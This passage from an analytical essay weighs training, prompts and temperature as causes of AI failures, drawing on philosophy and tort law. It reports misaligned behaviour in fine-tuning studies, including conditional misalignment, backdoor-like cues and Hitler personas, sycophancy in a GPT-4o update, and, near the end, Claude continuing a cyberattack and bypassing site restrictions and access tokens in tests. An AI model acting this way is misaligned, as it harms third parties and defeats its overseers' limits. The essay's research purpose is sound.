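The interaction is stronger when the formats differ more. Asking a model to choose between two outcomes and asking it to predict that same choice produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99. Formats that asked for different kinds of judgment produced rankings that barely agreed. A team comparing two wordings of the same system prompt would probably find a weaker interaction than Hung did.

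Even a change of tone can affect one model much more than another. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models survey questions about values and placed their answers on a map that social scientists use to compare countries. Making the system prompt friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B's answers by up to 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B's by at most 0.11.

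### Failures that need both training and a trigger

Fine-tuning experiments can isolate the effect of a single training run, which comparisons of finished models can't. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which they call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be almost invisible until the prompt contains something resembling the training examples.

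In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and others on secure code as a control. They then asked both sets of models eight open-ended questions, such as what they thought about gender roles, and sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1. Half of the test used ordinary prompts, and the other half added that the user was preparing materials for a class.

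| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt (%) | Misaligned answers, prompt about a class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0 | near 0 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

This is almost a pure conjunctive failure. Removing either factor prevents nearly all of the 7.1 points, and adding either one alone causes almost none. The Shapley value gives each factor about 3.55 points. With the four cells weighted equally, an analysis of variance attributes a third of the variance to training, a third to the prompt and a third to their interaction. Three of the rates are too close to zero to show whether the effects multiply, but on the percentage scale nearly the whole failure rate comes from the combination.

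Training on the same examples had much less effect on GPT-4o. Only 0.3% of its answers to the prompt about a class were misaligned, so there was almost no failure to divide among training, prompt and sampling.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried two common remedies, mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on harmless examples afterwards. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with and without a cue in the prompt. For the models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt telling the model to answer by filling in a code template. For the model trained on recipes, some of them for poisonous fish dishes, the cue was that the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

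| Training | Model | Without cue (%) | With cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
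| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless | GPT-4o | 0 | 8.7 |

GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers even with the code template, so the template was harmless by itself. An auditor who tested the first model only with ordinary prompts would conclude that training on insecure code had done almost no damage, while one who used only the code template would attribute about 22 points to the same training.

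The fifth row shows that developers can shrink an interaction as well as create one. Training on enough harmless data after the bad data lowered the failure rate with the cue to 0.4%. Mixing the same kind of harmless data in with the bad data was much less effective, even when harmless examples made up 80% of the total.

### Instructions given during training

A prompt can also change what a model learns. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak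 in Spanish" added to the Spanish examples. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

Both training runs used the same answers and differed only in the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. The instruction is a prompt, but it has its effect by changing the weights, so an auditor has to decide whether to list it under training or under prompts.

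The unwanted behaviour may still return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on mostly harmless examples that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. They trained some copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and others without it. They then asked the models their name and the eight open-ended questions, using a formatting request that had appeared with the 90 answers.

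| Instruction during training | Instruction during testing | Claims to be Hitler (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 31 | 11 |
| Yes | No | near 0 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | near 100 | 13 |

Whether inoculation helped therefore depends on the later prompt. It nearly eliminated the false identity when the prompt left out the instruction, but made the false identity almost certain when the prompt included the instruction. These figures exclude one of the ten inoculated copies, in which the method failed. Models trained without the instruction showed no consistent response to prompts that included it, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the last row.

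Chance during training also affected the results. When the test prompt asked the model to be funny while roleplaying, some inoculated copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, even though all were trained on the same data with the same settings. A developer who tested only one copy could therefore reach very different conclusions about the interaction depending on which copy it was.

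The effect is weaker under conditions closer to how companies train their main models. Dubiński and colleagues also used inoculation while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When a different model had written the wrong answers, repeating the instruction after training produced misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open-ended questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, as a model does in reinforcement learning, the figure was 11.6%.

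*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a company's production training. That study tested the model without the training instruction, so its results can't show how the model would behave with it. Riché and colleagues tried replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted behaviour. They attached the adapter during training and removed it afterwards. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker triggers for the unwanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, but it also preserved less of the behaviour they wanted. How strongly training and prompts interact therefore depends partly on the training method.

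All of these experiments used deliberately bad or artificial training data, but the effect of useful training can also depend on the prompt. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, fine-tuned a coding model to use new functions in software libraries and tested it on functions it hadn't seen. The training helped substantially when the prompt included documentation for the new function and very little when it didn't. This is partly because they kept only tasks that the original model had failed three times without documentation, and practice with other functions can't teach a model the name of one it has never seen. Even so, the number of coding failures that better training would prevent depends on what a developer's customers put in their prompts.

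### Temperature and repeated runs

The effect of sampling depends on how likely the failure already is. In the earlier example of a choice between two tokens, halving the temperature cut the bad token's probability from 10% to about 1%. If that probability had started at 80%, the same change would have raised it to 94%. Because halving the temperature can prevent most failures on one prompt and cause more on another, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

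There is good evidence that some prompts do produce errors this consistently. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took simple arithmetic word problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In three cases, a single number accounted for most of a model's failures:

- 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on a problem about sugar and water came when the recipe's ratio included one part water, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason
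- 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on a problem about juggling balls came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7
- 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on a third problem came when an area was 35.

These were the clearest cases. Failures were spread more evenly in some other combinations of model and problem. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures to analyse.

They also had each model solve a problem several times and took the majority answer. As they increased the number of runs, the remaining failures became more concentrated on a few inputs. Voting makes failures less frequent on problems the model usually gets right, but more frequent on problems where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets one problem wrong in 10% of runs and another wrong in 80%, and its wrong answer to each problem is always the same. With a majority vote over three runs,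 its failure rate falls to 2.8% on the first problem and rises to 89.6% on the second.

So the shop's sampling setting could have a positive share of the failure on one complaint and a negative share on another. Averaging over all complaints might then make the setting look irrelevant. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the effect of temperature itself, because they ran each model at its recommended setting.

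Larsen varied the temperature and found that full compliance with harmful requests was least common at the highest setting. The shop example is built so that a high temperature can only add failures, which is not true of language models in general.

Repeating runs doesn't remove the other interactions. Hung estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a study would reproduce a model's distinctive preferences. A study with five formats and five repetitions scores 0.35. Doubling the repetitions would raise this only to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. An investigator who can do more runs will often learn more by using different prompts than by repeating the same ones.

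Repeated runs with only one prompt can't show whether the prompt affects the amount of random variation. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated each survey question with ten random seeds under one wording, and separately tried 30 wordings. In 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question they could analyse, the combined variation from seeds and wordings was larger than the differences between models. But they didn't repeat the runs under the other wordings, so they couldn't tell whether, for example, a combative prompt makes a model's answers less stable. For the models they ran themselves, they also used temperature 1 to compare seeds and temperature 0 to compare wordings.

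### Which factors researchers have tested together

To measure an interaction, researchers have to *cross* the factors, testing each state of one with each state of the others. Most of these studies crossed training with prompt but kept the temperature fixed.

| Study | Training | Prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Models fine-tuned on different data | With and without a cue | 1 |
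| Liu and colleagues | Before and after fine-tuning | With and without documentation | Most probable token each time |
| Gringras | Six finished models | Direct and three scaffolds | 0, with one exception |
| Hung | Eight finished models, five analysed | Five question formats | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Three finished models | Many versions of each problem | Recommended settings |
| Larsen | Four finished models | 876 requests | Four settings |

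Larsen's study comes closest to crossing all three factors, but its results can't be arranged into a table like the shop's. It compared four different models instead of one model with and without a particular training run, and it varied the requests themselves instead of the instructions for handling the same request.

None of these studies therefore measures the kind of three-way interaction that accounts for 24 of the shop's 60 points. Filling in such a table for a real model would take little more work, because Dubiński and colleagues already have models trained with and without the insecure code, and prompts with and without the code template. Running the same test at a second temperature would supply the other four cells.

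## Whether one measure can serve repair, prevention and blame

Even if the shop knew the failure rate for every combination of training, prompt and temperature, it would have to decide what to calculate from those rates. To compare the methods, we can convert each one's three figures for the constructed example into percentages of their sum. This rescaling is only for comparison, because several of the methods don't aim at a fixed total.

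| Method | T (%) | P (%) | S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each factor acting alone | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| First-order variance share | 52 | 40 | 7 |
| Shapley effect (variance) | 50 | 41 | 10 |
| Total variance index | 48 | 41 | 11 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf index | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Shapley value | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Fall on removal, or probability of necessity | 41 | 38 | 22 |
| Average degree of responsibility (one shared random number) | 39 | 38 | 22 |
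| Probability of sufficiency with the other two present | 37 | 36 | 27 |

Every row ranks training first, the prompt second and temperature third. The methods agree because replacing a lower-ranked factor with a higher-ranked one always raises the failure rate. Replacing the provoking prompt with the flawed training run raises it from 2% to 4% at low temperature and from 4% to 8% at high temperature. Replacing the high temperature with the provoking prompt raises it from 0 to 2% with the clean model and from 8% to 30% with the flawed one. A method that fixes the order in which factors are added can still produce a different ranking. For example, the asymmetric Shapley value ranks training last when it adds training first.

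The methods agree much less about the size of the shares. Temperature's share is 0% if we count only what each factor does alone, 22% if we rescale the removal effects, and 27% if we rescale the probabilities of sufficiency. Someone who saw only one of these figures could conclude that temperature was irrelevant or that it accounted for more than a quarter of the failures.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

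Some philosophers doubt that any such figure measures causation. *More of a Cause?* (Sartorio 2019) argues that causal contributions only appear to come in degrees. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg 2026) summarises the puzzle behind this view. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Each assassin contributed more in the first version if contribution depends on how close a cause comes to being sufficient, but more in the second if it depends on how close a cause comes to being necessary.

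The same problem can arise with a single outcome. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* describes a dish made largely of black beans and flavoured with cilantro. Other beans would have done just as well, but no other herb would. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while only the cilantro is necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

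A chatbot could have the same structure. Suppose one makes false promises in 40% of runs if its training run was flawed, if it has an old instruction to reassure customers, or both. A newer instruction never to mention delays causes no failures alone but raises the rate to 60% when at least one of the other two factors is present.

| Factor | Rise when acting alone (points) | Fall on removal (points) | Shapley value (points) |
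|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed training | 40 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Old instruction | 40 | 0 | 23.3 |
| New instruction | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |

In this case, the methods even rank the causes differently. The flawed training does the most damage on its own and is tied for the largest Shapley value, but undoing it would not prevent even one failure in a hundred.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that we don't need degrees of causation. Their opponents say we need them to explain why one person is more responsible than another for the same harm. In one case, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the water, but almost all of another's evaporates. Baron and colleagues say we can explain why the first is more to blame by saying that he caused more pollution, without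 adding that he was "more of a cause". When the effect has no amount, as with a death, they say we can point to something else that comes in degrees, such as negligence or how close each act came to being necessary.

They also argue that a single degree of causation would be misleading, and use their own paper as an example. Suppose author A had the idea, without which the paper would not exist, but did almost no work. B put in most of the hours, on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. The others might be most grateful to A and also think that A should do the rewriting. A figure for how much each author "caused" the paper would not help them decide whom to thank or who should rewrite it.

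Someone might try to combine the different measures into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues reply with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. When there are three or more things to rank, no procedure for combining several rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of rankings
- if every ranking puts one thing above another, so does the combined ranking
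- the combined order of two things depends only on how they compare with each other
- no one ranking always decides the result.

This seems to me too quick as an argument against ranking the causes of a particular failure.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible case, but all nine methods rank the shop's three factors in the same order, so any sensible combination of them would too. The theorem applies only to rankings, so we could avoid it by adding up the sizes of the effects, but we would then have to choose weights. For the chatbot with two instructions, training scores higher than the new instruction unless removal is given more than twice the weight of acting alone, and the failure rates don't determine how much weight removal should have.

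Baron and colleagues limit their argument to single events. They find it plausible that one type of cause can be stronger than another, as when people say that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. They could therefore accept comparing how much training and prompts raise failure rates, while denying that training was "more of a cause" of a false promise to one customer.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies to Sartorio that conflicting measures don't show that there is nothing to measure. Ethical theories often disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. This is a fair answer to the assassins puzzle, but it works less well against the co-authors example, where the measures conflict because they serve different purposes, not because they are rival answers to one question.

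Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation because people use them. In one experiment they cite, participants were sometimes completely confident that something was a weak cause, so their ratings didn't just express uncertainty. Other experiments show that the ratings follow consistent patterns. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause. If either is enough, they give the more probable event, heads, the higher rating. If a chatbot fails only when two flaws are both present, people might likewise rate the rarer flaw as more of a cause.

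Scientists also need a way to choose among causes, because they usually have too many. Illari and colleagues discuss a map of the influences on obesity that has 108 factors and about 300 links. They also cite a study covering 16 subjects, in which people made better decisions when they saw only the causal information they needed. People did no better with the most complex causal models than with no information. An engineer faces a similar problem, because a system prompt can have hundreds of lines.

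Illari and colleagues accept that there is no single correct measure. When a person with diabetes has an episode of low blood glucose, researchers can estimate how much exercise changed its probability, timing and severity. The person can then use whichever figure matters most to them. But this example also supports Baron and colleagues, because each figure is useful only to someone who knows what it measures. Both groups agree that degrees of causation can't determine moral responsibility. Whether to call the figures "degrees of causation" matters little to the shop, as long as each is labeled with its measure.

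### Repair

To repair its chatbot, the shop needs to know how much each change it could make would lower the failure rate. The removal effects are 56 points for undoing the flawed training, 52 for a neutral prompt and 30 for a low temperature. The shop may be unable to undo the training, but it can rewrite the prompt in minutes. A neutral prompt would then be its best first step, even though every method in the opening table ranks training higher.

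Each repair changes how much the next one helps. Once the prompt is neutral, the failure rate is 8%, and lowering the temperature removes 4 points instead of 30. An engineer planning several repairs therefore needs the failure rates for the combinations, not just the removal effects.

Sometimes no single removal helps. In the chatbot with two instructions, the shop would have to both undo the training and delete the old instruction to bring the rate down from 60% to 0. Removing one factor at a time would never reveal this. The degree of responsibility handles this case better because it allows for changes to other factors at the same time.

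The best repair may also be something that nobody listed as a cause. Suppose the shop adds a check that compares each promise of a refund with the payment records and blocks nine in ten of the false promises. The failure rate would fall from 60% to 6%, lower than with a neutral prompt. The methods give the missing check a share of the failure only if an investigator lists it as a cause. The same problem arose with Sharma's payment agents, where a method that examined only the agent's steps recovered none of the money lost through faulty messages.

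### Prevention

A company that wants to prevent future failures needs to know how common each factor will be, as well as what effect it has. Suppose a company expects to launch many chatbots like the shop's. A fifth of them will have the flawed training, half a provoking prompt and half a high temperature, all independently. The company can take only one precaution.

| Precaution | Average failure rate (%) | Failures prevented (points) |
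|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | – |
| Screen out flawed training | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Ban provoking prompts | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Ban high temperatures | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Banning provoking prompts prevents slightly more failures than screening out flawed training, because provoking prompts are more common. If half the chatbots had the flawed training, screening would prevent more, lowering the failure rate by 12 percentage points compared with 10.5 for banning the prompts. The shop's failing chatbot is the same in both cases, so the company could not use a share calculated from that chatbot alone to choose between the precautions.

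Courts and regulators can also prevent harm by making companies pay for it, but a rule that divides the harm fairly may not give each company enough reason to be careful. Suppose each percentage point of the shop's failure rate costs customers $1,000. If the developer pays according to training's Shapley value, it owes $26,000. Repairing the flawed training would save customers $56,000, so the repair is worth making if it costs $40,000. But the developer would save only $26,000 by making it, so it would lose $14,000.

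Charging for each factor's full removal effect would solve this, but it would collect $138,000 for $60,000 of harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, describe the same conflict in accident law. Suppose one person causes an injury and a second makes it worse. To minimize the total cost of accidents, a court may have to charge the first person for the whole injury and the second for the part he added. The victim would then be overcompensated unless some of the money went elsewhere. Ferey and Dehez think people could also see such charges as unfair, because together the injurers would pay for more harm than they caused.

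This doesn't always count against the Shapley value. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that it gives injurers optimal incentives when they act simultaneously. In the refund example, a developer that expects the shop to use a neutral prompt and a low temperature will expect to pay for 4 points, which is all the harm the flawed training would then do. The developer's incentive is too weak only when it expects the shop to be careless as well.

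### Blame

Blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, imagine two companies that each dump enough chemicals into a river to kill all the fish of one species. If a third company does the same, they see no reason to hold the first company any less responsible. Otherwise a wrongdoer could reduce its blame by inviting others to join in. Kaiserman calls the opposite view the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie with a limited number of slices.

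The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility both fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when the third company joins. This drop makes sense for dividing a bill, and in the degree of responsibility it also reflects that more companies would have had to act differently. Neither is a good reason to blame the first company less.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think that the right measure depends on its purpose, and that for moral responsibility it should be how close a cause comes to being sufficient. In another of their cases, ten units of chemicals are just enough to kill the fish. One company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both acts are necessary, but the first company seems more responsible. The Shapley value would divide the harm equally, since neither company would have killed the fish alone. It would give nine tenths to the larger polluter only if we counted each unit as a separate factor.

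It is hard to apply this idea to training and prompts, which have no common unit. Blame also depends on more than causation. In an example from Baron and colleagues, one director of a bankrupt company lost a million dollars through mild carelessness common among directors. Another lost a hundred thousand through gross negligence, such as taking out unauthorised loans. The director who lost less was more negligent. Similarly, to decide how much to blame the developer and the shop, we would want to know whether the developer had warned its customers about the flaw and whether the shop had tested its prompt, although neither fact would change the failure rates.

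### How courts divide a harm

Courts have to divide compensation even when the harm has no natural parts. Ferey and Dehez describe the procedure in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a guide to American law from the American Law Institute. The court first divides the harm, as far as it can, into parts that different groups of people caused. For each part it can't divide further, it assigns each person involved a percentage of responsibility. Each person then pays the sum of their shares across all the parts.

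An English court applied the same logic in *Webb v Barclays Bank* in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank was responsible for the fall. It also shared responsibility for the amputation, because without the fall Mrs Webb would not have been in the hospital's care. The court thought the hospital much more at fault for the amputation, so it assigned 25% of the further harm to the bank and 75% to the hospital.

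| | Bank (£) | Hospital (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the fall | 53,945 | 0 |
| Further harm from the amputation | 28,002 | 84,006 |
| Total | 81,947 | 84,006 |

If the court had split the further harm equally, the bank would have paid £109,949, its Shapley value. The actual award is a weighted Shapley value, which divides the joint harm according to weights that can reflect fault. Dehez and Ferey had proposed this rule for harms with several causes in *How to share joint liability* (2013). They call a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it, meaning that each group pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm that would have disappeared without it. They show that weighted Shapley values always meet this standard, and that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights.

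We can apply the procedure to the refund chatbot if the shop controls both the prompt and the temperature. The developer's flawed training and the shop's choices each cause 4 points of failure on their own. The other 52 points occur only when the two are combined.

| Responsibility for the joint 52 points | Developer (points) | Shop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 75%, shop 25% | 43 | 17 |
| Equal | 30 | 30 |
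| Developer 25%, shop 75% | 17 | 43 |

Based on the failure rates, the developer must pay for at least 4 points and at most 56. The range is this wide because the causes interact so strongly, and the amount within it depends on the judgment of fault.

This also weakens Ferey and Dehez's suggestion, with *Webb* as an example, that courts already use the logic of the weighted Shapley value. Any award that made the bank pay between £53,945 and the full £165,953 would have matched some set of weights. The court did separate the two steps, first tracing the harm to its causes and then judging fault, but the case doesn't show that it had any particular rule in mind for the joint part.

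The order of events matters in *Webb* because the fall injured Mrs Webb before the hospital gave its advice, so the hospital didn't have to pay for that injury. The developer also acted before the shop did, but no customer had suffered harm by then. Acting first therefore doesn't make the developer solely responsible for any of the 60 points.

A court may assign equal shares when it has no basis for unequal ones. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez quote a set of principles for European tort law that presumes equal shares when it is certain that no single activity caused all the harm or any identifiable part of it. Bruno Deffains, introducing a reprint of their other paper, says French courts divide a joint harm by the seriousness of each fault and its causal role. If nobody was at fault, they use the causal role alone or, failing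 that, equal shares.

The same paper on overdetermined causes describes two campers who each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither fire passes the but-for test, but the Restatement counts each camper's negligence as a cause, and the Shapley value gives each camper half.

Courts sometimes consider what would have happened anyway. In an American case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge and grabbed an electric wire that a company had negligently left exposed. The shock killed him, but the fall would have hurt him badly in any case, so, according to Ferey and Dehez, the court greatly reduced what the company had to pay. Unlike in the campfire case, the other cause was an accident, not somebody else's negligence. Ignoring the fall would have made the company pay for harm the boy would have suffered anyway,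 but if a court excused each person because the other's fire would have burned the lodge, the owner would get nothing from two people who were both at fault.

Economists have made similar proposals for cartels, in which several companies agree to overcharge their customers. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* starts from several requirements, including that the division shouldn't depend on whether a court handles several damages separately or together. It concludes that the Shapley value is the best way to divide the compensation by relative responsibility. A court that wanted to consider how the companies behaved, as well as how much each raised prices, would still need weights.

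### What companies report after an incident

Companies that investigate their own AI failures usually want to repair them, and their reports reflect this. OpenAI assigned no percentages to the causes when it explained why an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

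The evidence that these changes interacted is weaker than it looks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery at the time, so one change might have caused most of the flattery without anyone noticing. To find out, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the changes and measure how much each model flattered its users.

OpenAI didn't need to know this to repair the problem. It first changed the system prompt, which was not a suspected cause but was the quickest thing to change. This reduced much of the harm. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

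Anthropic investigated why Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 and found causes that were easier to separate. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reports a separate mitigation for each cause.

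Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. This figure is the error's share of traffic, not its share of the blame for bad answers. Some of those requests would have received good answers despite the error, and since the three problems overlapped, others may have been affected by more than one.

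In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates of each:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model spends less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug repeatedly deletes the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt limits the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April |

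The dates help divide the failures among the three changes. The limit on length can't have caused any bad answers before 16 April, and the other two changes can't have caused any after 10 April. Those two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. During those days, a user who returned to an old session might have received a bad answer because of either change or both.

Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each. On one evaluation, the line limiting length lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had written the line to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but the equal drop for the older model meant this test showed no sign of an interaction with training. Anthropic also reports that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing a line shows its effect with the other changes in place, which is what a repair requires,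 but not how much of the 3% depended on those changes.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was hard to reproduce for a similar reason. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested it there saw nothing wrong and could have concluded that the bug had no effect.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which Claude had taken actions that nobody intended. One of the more serious cases occurred during cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic edited the transcript to include clearer signs that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. This is evidence that the model did not need to believe that nothing was real to act this way, although such a belief may have made the behaviour more likely. Anthropic thinks such actions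 are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, both the instructions and the training are needed to explain the actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups less serious cases by what Claude did. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in others it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. These categories help readers judge the harm, but failures in the same category could have quite different causes.

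*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Without that access, Claude can't submit a form on a real website during a test, whether its training or its instructions would have led it to try. This repair would be far less practical for a customer who uses Claude to fill in forms.
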